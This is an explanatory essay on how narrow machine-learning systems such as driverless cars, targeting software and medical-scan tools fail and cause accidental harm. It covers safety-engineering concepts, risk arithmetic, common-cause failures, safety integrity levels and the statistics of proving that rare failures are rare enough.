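# How narrow machine-learning systems fail, and the risk of accidental harm in cars, weapons, medicine and assistants

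## What counts as a narrow system, a failure and an accident

A narrow machine-learning system is software that has learned one bounded job from examples and that an organisation uses for that job. Such systems steer cars, flag targets for armed forces, mark suspicious areas on medical scans, compare faces with police photographs and answer customers' questions. All of them make mistakes, but the number of mistakes alone is a poor guide to danger. A phone that mishears a song title delays its owner by a few seconds, while a car whose software overlooks someone crossing the road can kill that person.

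Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers both study the problem, but their professions developed separately. Machine-learning researchers measure how often a model's outputs are wrong, while safety engineers, whose methods come from work on aircraft, reactors and railways, ask what happens to people when something goes wrong. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its main finding was that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures and have yet to reconcile them. The two communities also use some of the same words in different senses.

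### Learning from examples

In a conventional program, an engineer specifies what the computer must do in each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning, the method behind most current systems, as a way to do without those hand-written instructions. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, people collect photographs of streets and label the pedestrians in them. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with a number, called a weight, on each connection between them. For every photograph the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss function scores how wrong that output is. Missing a pedestrian, labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian or getting a position wrong by a metre all raise the score. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the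 score, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as a face.

Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian is. A reviewer of ordinary code can search for the line that deals with wheelchair users and notice if it is missing. In a neural network, whatever corresponds to that line is spread across millions or billions of weights. The National Academies explain that researchers can tell that a network extracts informative features from an image, but struggle to determine how the network defines those features and where each one stops. Researchers therefore cannot inspect the network for such gaps.

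Training also leaves errors behind, so a learned detector's output is always an estimate. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a network with zero loss on its training photographs can go wrong on new ones. Mathematical guarantees exist, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice, most obviously that the data in use will resemble the training data. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

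### What makes a system narrow

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines narrow AI as AI focused on defined tasks that address a specific problem. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which covers only systems built for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Self-driving cars count as narrow in current usage, even though driving involves much more than playing chess does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow and its subject is general-purpose AI.

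Chatbots and voice assistants are harder to classify, because the models inside them can do many things. But a model is only one part of a system. A developer can add content filters and a user interface to a general model to make a product that a bank uses to answer questions about accounts. That product has one bounded function, although the same model could also write verse or computer code. It makes sense to classify the product as narrow based on its function, because the function determines what counts as a wrong answer and who gets hurt by one.

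The drawback of classifying systems by job is that some can do things outside their job. A pedestrian detector cannot give medical advice, but the bank's system may well reply to a customer who types in a question about chest pains. The National Academies similarly note that models trained on huge and varied collections of data have a much broader scope than anything before them, which makes it harder to describe the conditions under which anyone has shown them to be safe.

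### From a wrong output to an injury

An error is a single wrong output. A detection system makes a false positive when it reports something that isn't there, and a false negative when it misses something that is. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by changing how much evidence the system requires before it raises an alarm. A failure mode is a particular way a system departs from what it is meant to do, such as overlooking people in dark clothing or braking for shadows.

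Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for what follows an error. Much of it comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards that is better known as Guide 51. The National Academies adapted their own definitions from it. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare, catastrophic reactor meltdown can be compared with a common, moderate car crash. The probability depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe system still carries some risk. What is tolerable depends on the values of a society at a given time. It can also depend on use,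 and the National Academies give the example of the same aircraft having to meet different levels of tolerable risk in commercial and military service.

Guide 51 has no entry for "accident". In writing on AI, the word usually means harm that neither the maker nor the user of a system intended. Arnold and Toner (2021) likewise distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A missile strike on a school bus that software had labelled as an enemy vehicle is an accident, at least if nobody tampered with the software or the bus, whereas a strike that kills the person the operator aimed at is intended harm. Arnold and Toner also count false arrests after mistaken face matches as accidents, which Guide 51's definition of harm would exclude unless somebody was hurt or lost property. Their broader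 sense is more useful for face recognition, where the damage is mostly to people's liberty.

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at dusk in front of a car with automated braking. The camera records her, but the detector returns no pedestrian. This false negative is the error. The car may still brake, because a radar may pick her up or the detector may find her in the next image. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) stresses that many errors stay inside a system and never affect what it delivers. (The paper uses "error" for a deviation anywhere in a system's state, which includes the detector's wrong output if the system is the whole car.) If neither the radar nor the detector finds her, the car keeps its speed, and the car as a whole has failed. The moving car is the hazard. An alert driver can still brake, and the woman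 can still jump back. If they do not, the car hits her, and whether she is bruised or killed depends largely on its speed at impact.

The same oversight can have very different results. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates driving software that is perfect except that it may overlook a hazard when entering one of four braking states. An oversight can lead to a serious accident when the software is entering a fast-braking state, and to a minor one when it is entering a slow-braking state.

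Engineers also trace the chain backwards with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure of the whole system and branches into the component failures that could cause it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains a fault tree for a braking system with a learned sign detector. In that tree, one possible cause of a malfunctioning alert is a malfunction of the detector, which may either falsely confirm the sign (a false positive) or fail to confirm it (a false negative).

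### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner sort failures into three classes taken from a safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They illustrate each class with invented scenarios, most of them based on real incidents.

A failure of robustness occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In one scenario, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake for any human face close to the windscreen. City buses then start carrying concert advertisements that show the singer's face, and the taxis brake suddenly whenever they come near a bus.

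In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In one scenario, navigation apps route drivers around a blocked motorway and down side streets that are empty because a wildfire has forced the residents out. The apps' routing rule accounts for traffic but not fire.

Assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation. In one example, a tanker's vision system gives no alarm as the ship approaches half-submerged debris in fog, and the company's technicians cannot work out why. Captains have come to trust the system so much that they sometimes sail without a human lookout.

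The classes overlap. The taxi case appears under robustness because printed faces were not in the engineers' tests. It could equally be called a failure of specification, since the engineers wanted the car to brake for people and gave it a rule about faces. More varied test data would help if the problem is robustness, while a problem of specification calls for a different rule. Systems engineers make the same distinction between verification (whether a system meets its specification) and validation (whether the specification and the finished system meet the need), and a system can pass verification but fail validation.

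Some failures start in the connections between a model, its data feeds and the people around it. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer at a grid operator who accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed. The data show a huge surplus of electricity, and a utility's software shuts down several power stations within seconds. In another of their scenarios, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant, the control system keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the vents open, and chlorine escapes. In a third, ambulance dispatchers notice that their software is sending every patient in New York to a few hospitals in Queens, but they do nothing because its odd choices had worked out before. Accepting a machine's output despite other evidence, as the dispatchers do, is called automation bias.

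A test of the model alone would find none of this. Like such a test, the fault-tree analysis of the sign detector assumes a working, calibrated camera, no look-alike signs in view, and no data corruption between components. These simplifications are reasonable for a worked example, but a real system can fail when any of them doesn't hold. For this reason, analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis, a method listed in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to examine interactions between parts, people and surroundings as well as broken components.

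### Systems that break and systems that work as designed

Traditional safety engineering concentrates on malfunctions, such as a memory chip corrupting a value or a programming mistake disabling the brakes under a rare combination of signals. Protection against such hazards is called functional safety, and the ISO 26262 series of standards covers it for cars.

A car can also cause a crash when all its parts work and its software runs as written. ISO (2022), in the standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. ISO calls the circumstance that triggers such a mistake a triggering condition, and the weakness it exposes a functional insufficiency. The weakness may be in performance, such as a short-range sensor or an inaccurate classifier, or in the specification,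 such as a list of things the car must handle that omits an uncommon road sign. "Safety of the intended functionality" means the absence of unreasonable risk from either kind of weakness.

Learned components mostly fail in this way, and ISO names machine learning as an area where such weaknesses are particularly relevant. In the case of the pedestrian missed at dusk, a mechanic who examined the car afterwards would find nothing to replace, and an identical new computer would make the same error in the same light.

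ISO concedes that one could regard a functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault. It has a separate standard because the older series covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, which doesn't help when the function itself is the problem. The remedies also differ, because engineers can address an insufficiency by improving the sensors or the algorithm, handing control back to the driver, or narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work). Narrowing the domain relies on people keeping to its limits. ISO's standard covers the driver who switches on a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to respond to a stop sign, and the driver who falls asleep while using an assistant that needs constant supervision. ISO classes both as misuse, although neither driver means any harm and a manufacturer can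 foresee both.

### What an error rate needs

A system's error rate depends on what is counted. If a detector processes ten images a second and fails to detect a pedestrian for half a second, it makes five errors when counted by image, but none when counted by pedestrian, provided it detects the pedestrian in time. False positives and false negatives need separate counts, because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false positives but misses every pedestrian.

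The count must then be divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the errors occurred. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies estimate that at this rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Rates with different exposures can't be compared directly. The National Academies contrast an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on a well-known image-labelling test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards make possible for critical subsystems. The gap is enormous on any reading, but the first rate is per image, while engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. Measuring the gap would require knowing how many images the system handles in an hour and what share of its errors lead to failures.

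The third requirement is a human baseline, the rate at which people make the same error at the same task under the same conditions. ISO offers something close to this, "one accident per X km", derived from traffic statistics, as a criterion for acceptable risk. Such comparisons tend to go wrong when the conditions differ. For example, a fleet of driverless cars might have two injury crashes per million miles on dry city streets in daylight. If people driving those same streets at those same hours have only one, the fleet is twice as dangerous. It would still look safer than human drivers if it were compared with a national average of three, which includes driving in snow, in the dark and after drinking.

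## Why the same error does more harm in a safety-critical setting

The harm to expect from a system over some period is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = N × p × u × s

The expected harm from a system's errors is N × p × u × s, where N is the number of decisions the system makes, p is the chance that a given decision is wrong, u is the chance that no person or safeguard corrects the error in time, and s is the severity of the harm that follows. This is the safety engineer's definition of risk with the probability broken into parts. Even if learned systems are wrong no more often in cars or weapons than in shopping, the other three factors can make one use thousands of times more dangerous than another.

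### What raises each factor

The most obvious difference is how severe the harm can be. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that a driverless car can kill, whereas a chatbot may produce nonsense. Severity also depends on the surroundings. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, says rigid obstacles near runways have probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones.

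Severe harm is often irreversible, and this affects u. A shop can still correct a wrong order with a refund a week later, but a car's failure to detect a pedestrian has to be corrected before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, there is less than a second and a half for anyone to notice and brake. Arnold and Toner say severe AI accidents are more likely when systems operate too fast for humans to intervene, and people who supervise automation are often slow to take over.

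The number of decisions, N, rises because machines that control physical processes have to make decisions continuously. An obstacle detector runs for as long as the car is moving, rather than only when someone opens an app, as a film recommender does.

Tight coupling raises both u and s. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. Arnold and Toner imagine a missile-defence system that mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

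Unlike a viewer who chose a film service, a pedestrian never agreed to the software in the car that hits her. Consent doesn't change the expected number of injuries, but it does change how much harm a society will tolerate. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is stricter about risks imposed on people. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable chance of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public.

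### A film recommender and an obstacle detector

Suppose that a film recommender and a car's obstacle detector each make one error in every 10,000 decisions, and that each of the detector's errors is a missed obstacle. The recommender offers a viewer 20 films an evening, so she gets one bad suggestion in 500 evenings and wastes ten minutes on it. The detector makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, so it misses an obstacle 3.6 times an hour. If she drives for an hour a day, it misses an obstacle 1,800 times over the same 500 days.

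Nearly all of these misses are harmless because the obstacle is far away, the radar detects it or the next image shows it. If one miss in a million injures somebody, a million such cars would injure 1,800 people in 500 days. Over the same period, a million viewers of the film service would get a million bad suggestions without anyone being hurt.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. An engineer might try to calculate it instead. A single miss lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Suppose it takes five misses in a row, or half a second, to put someone in danger. If the errors were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of five in a row would be 1/10,000 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10²⁰. This would happen about once in 300 billion years of driving.

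### Errors that arrive together

Errors in successive images are correlated, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If dusk and a dark coat cause a miss in the first, they are still there in the second. Suppose that after one miss the chance of another in the next image is 90 percent, while the overall rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The detector still makes 3.6 misses an hour on average, but they now come in runs averaging ten images. A run starts about every three hours, and two thirds of the runs last half a second or longer, so the car's detector fails for at least half a second about once every four hours.

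The 90 percent is also invented, and a real figure would have to come from measurements on a particular detector. But the conclusion holds even if the figure is much lower. If the chance of a second miss is only 10 percent, a half-second run of misses still occurs about once in 3,000 hours. The simple multiplication fails because it treats each image as independent of the one before.

Failures that happen together can do more harm than the same number spread over time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, one car fails each day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more cars fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the cars run the same software and the same rare condition defeats it, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 in one day. The average is still one a day, so the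 formula gives the same expected harm if the damage from each failure doesn't depend on how many other cars fail. In practice, a thousand crashes in one day would overwhelm ambulances and hospitals, and people would die of injuries they would otherwise have survived.

HSE treats clustered deaths separately for this kind of reason. For a major industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years, even though 50 deaths in 5,000 years is an average of only one a century.

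Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one defect makes several units fail together. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an airliner that left Miami with three engines, any of which was supposed to back up the others. All three lost oil pressure because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their sealing rings. Fleets of cars can fail in the same way. Cummings mentions a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise robotaxis after they had all lost contact with their operations centre. Arnold and Toner point out that if a whole fleet uses one image-recognition algorithm, a flaw in it could make any of the cars crash. Robotaxis have passed stopped school buses because of a fault in their shared software.

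A backup only helps if it doesn't share the defect. A second copy of the detector would miss the same dark coat. In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only when its designers can show that it has no potential for common-cause failure with the other layers. Radar comes closer to meeting this standard than a second camera, although heavy rain may impair both.

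### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no amount of care will prevent accidents. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and based it on two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand. If the system is also tightly coupled, small failures combine unpredictably and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called these normal accidents. According to a *Book Review* of his work, they are normal because the system's characteristics leave it open to them, whether they are common or rare.

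On this view, added safety devices can make things worse because they add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

The theory also applies outside heavy industry. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, an entry on a US patient-safety site, describes many health-care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because some hospital processes must finish within a certain time once begun. A misread scan is easier to correct at a routine screening clinic than in an emergency department where the patient is already being treated.

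Dulac and her co-authors accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They object mainly that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, or loosen the coupling. Their best example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with tightly controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes an accident. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. Lifeboats, for example, help regardless of why a ship sinks.

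In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argues that many modern accidents involve no failed component. They do not fit the usual account, in which an accident is a chain of failures and the remedy is to make each component more reliable. For example, the Mars Polar Lander was lost after its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted these as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but in Leveson's terms, nobody had adequate control over the interaction between them. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators, which designers can protect by identifying dangerous interactions and preventing them.

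The dispute is about whether a system can lose its complexity and tight coupling and still do its job. Nobody can list all the conditions under which a learned detector will miss a pedestrian, but Leveson's approach doesn't need a complete list. Engineers can limit a car's speed near a school without knowing why the detector might fail there. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car slow down and leave more space in unfamiliar situations. This makes the journey longer but gives everyone else more time to react. It is harder to see an equivalent for a missile-defence system, which can't do its job if it waits.

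### How much failure the standards allow

Safety standards turn these concerns into numbers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Higher levels demand more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation. For equipment in frequent or continuous use, Rausand gives these ceilings on dangerous failures:

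| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | At most one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 11,400 years |

The imaginary detector that goes blind for half a second every four hours fails more than 20,000 times as often as even SIL 1 allows. The comparison is rough, because nobody would be in the car's path during most of those half-seconds. If its errors were independent, the same detector would easily meet SIL 4.

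The required level depends on how much risk is tolerable. HSE divides risks into three regions. Above the limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, a risk of death is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate it for the benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls the figures guidelines and notes that most industries do far better than the upper limits. They need to, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for everyone in a city of a million people would mean 100 deaths a year.

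Commercial aviation shows what conventional engineering has achieved. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. The numbers are so small that single years vary a lot, so five-year averages are more useful. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. If a flight lasts two hours on average, the recent rate is about one fatal accident in 11 million hours. That rate covers all causes, including weather and pilots' mistakes, so dangerous failures of any one subsystem have to be rarer still.

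This record depends on more than the aircraft. Over the same five years, airlines registered in Africa had 5.4 jet accidents per million flights and airlines in North Asia had 0.14, although airlines everywhere buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers. Each figure is based on only a few accidents a year, but a nearly fortyfold difference is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system. That system can also fail at the design stage. Arnold and Toner give the example of the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed and tested under intense competitive pressure. Two of the aircraft, which used no machine learning, crashed and killed hundreds of people.

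### Redundancy, scale and the human alternative

Aviation's record also suggests that a safety-critical product may well do less harm than a carelessly made trivial one, because regulated industries surround dangerous equipment with backups and years of testing, which lower p and u. High stakes alone therefore don't imply a high accident rate. Aviation's record doesn't show whether the same protections work on learned components.

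Redundancy may not prevent such harm. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus although its lidar, a laser range-finder, had correctly detected the bus. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that Cruise blamed a faulty model, which had guessed the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the lidar data. The car had a second sensor but relied on one model to determine whether to use that sensor's data.

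The standards also fit learned software badly. Under IEC 61508, the amount of backup hardware a device needs depends on the share of its random hardware failures that are harmless or caught by automatic checks. When a detector misses a person in a dark coat, no hardware has failed, so the calculation doesn't count the miss. The National Academies report that established methods for validating software are generally incompatible with components that nobody wrote from a specification, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. They also conclude that some systems already in public use lack the safety properties that would protect the public.

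Another objection is that N can be enormous for a low-stakes product. If a billion people each see 20 film suggestions a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means two million bad suggestions. At ten minutes each, they waste about 38 years of human time every day. Whether this is worse than a few deaths depends on whether small losses to many people can add up to a large loss to one. HSE distinguishes a utility-based criterion, which weighs total benefits against total costs, from an equity-based one, which limits the risk to any individual. Its framework applies the equity-based criterion to the highest risks, and no film viewer's risk comes near such a limit.

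The objection is stronger when a few of a mass product's errors do serious harm. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in ten million leads to an injury, it injures 100 people a day, although each user's risk is tiny. HSE also recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total. Arnold and Toner cite social media algorithms that promoted harmful content and contributed to violence. The claim about safety-critical settings therefore holds for a single error, but it can't be used to rank products by total harm.

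A flawed machine may still do less harm than the human it replaces. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people in Britain every year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. For cars, the relevant comparison is between the expected harm from the software and the expected harm from the drivers it replaces, and crash statistics from driverless fleets now provide some evidence. Advocates often rely on a weaker argument, that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents. Cummings objects that the US regulator that published the figure described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Automation also introduces new errors, which programmers make long before the crash.

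Some people can end up worse off even when the average risk falls. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, one of them among the city's 10,000 wheelchair users. Driverless cars then cut the total to 50, but 30 of those killed are wheelchair users because of a gap in the cars' training photographs. The average risk has halved, but a wheelchair user's risk has risen thirtyfold to 3 in 1,000 a year, 30 times HSE's limit for the public.

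## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

Safety standards set limits as low as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and about one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show that a learned system meets limits like these, testers have to run it and count the failures. If failures are rare enough, the count will be zero, and a longer run without failures is stronger evidence that the system meets the limit.

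### What a clean record proves

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a death. If the true risk of death were 1 in 100, she would still have a 37 percent chance of this record, so it doesn't rule that risk out. If the risk were 3 in 100, the chance would be just under 5 percent. Statisticians conventionally use a 5 percent cutoff, so they would put an upper bound of about 3 in 100 on her risk, with 95 percent confidence.

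The same reasoning works for any amount of exposure. If each unit (an operation, a mile, an hour) has a chance p of failure, and the units are independent, the chance of n units without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

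The result is an upper bound, so the surgeon's real risk may be far below 3 in 100. "95 percent confidence" means that if the risk were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance the risk is below the bound.

Once some failures have occurred, the calculation needs the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of independent events. With a failure rate of λ, the expected number of failures over n units is m = λn, and the chance of seeing exactly k failures is

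e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

If m failures are expected, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which equals 0.05 when m is about 3. This again gives the rule of three. The chance of seeing at most one failure is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 0.05 when m is 4.74, so the bound on the failure rate after n trials with one failure is 4.74/n.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

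Kalra and Paddock call this a lower limit because real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and each death during the test raises the mileage required. The first row below is theirs, and the others follow from the Poisson formula.

| Deaths during the test | Upper bound on the death rate after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
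| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 1.56 billion |

Even a fleet safer than human drivers would often fail the test in the first row. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have a 5 percent chance of having no deaths. That chance would be 22 percent for a fleet twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe.

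Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is barely statistically significant, and a test of that length would miss the improvement about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the chance of detecting it to 80 percent would require more than 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the 100 cars 518 years. For a 5 percent improvement, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

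The largest driverless fleet, run by Waymo, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the minimum in the table and about a fortieth of the 11 billion. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human death rate and raise the mileage a driverless fleet needs.

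A large improvement would take fewer miles to show. A fleet with a death rate 80 percent below the human rate would have about an 87 percent chance of passing a test that allows no more than two deaths in 578 million miles. Waymo could reach that mileage by roughly doubling its total. But it accumulated its miles by running a service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before selling cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road.

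### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a stricter target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for a single electronic function on an airliner. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the flying time of the world's airliners at 50 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need 60 years.

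*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

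They then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

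Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, showing that the system meets Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. A flight-control system or a camera-based pedestrian detector receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Someone also has to determine whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

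Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including redundant designs and good engineering practice. All this evidence together supported stronger claims than testing alone, but those claims still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that their basic conclusion still held. Requirements had become stricter by then. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

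Littlewood and Strigini deny setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed at the lowest safety integrity level, 1,000 units need to run for only 300 hours each without a failure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard in that case.

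A system's failure rate can be much lower than testing can prove. Bishop takes one failure in 10,000 hours as roughly the lowest rate that testing can demonstrate. If avionics failed that often, and each aircraft had 100 critical systems, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year, from all causes.

### Updates, new conditions and clusters

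All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant and that failures are independent. Learned systems in use violate both assumptions.

A software update may change the failure rate, so strictly speaking the count of miles should restart with each release. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that researchers routinely group different makers' versions of features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected crashes so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the latest version. If the 271.3 million miles were spread evenly over 20 releases, the upper bound on the death rate for a release with no deaths would still be about 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate.

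Bishop makes the updates part of the argument for safety. If engineers fix each fault after it causes a failure, the number of accidents over a fleet's whole life has a ceiling:

expected accidents ≤ N × (chance that a failure causes an accident) / (chance that a failure leads to a successful fix)

N is the number of dangerous faults in the software. In his example, there is one fault, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and engineers have a one-in-ten chance of fixing the fault after each failure. That gives an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents if the fleet is grounded during each attempted fix. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the number of accidents roughly doubles.

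Bishop acknowledges that regulators don't accept this kind of argument and that it could expose early users to more risk than later ones. The argument also fits learned software poorly, because retraining a model to detect people in dark coats may change how it responds to something else.

Changes in operating conditions undermine the count even if the software stays the same. The National Academies describe a learned drone controller that beat a champion human pilot but lost easily to human champions after the organisers slightly altered the track. Any number of laps on the old track would have been poor evidence of how it would fly on the new one. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its record can't show how its cars would drive in snow. The human benchmark also changes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

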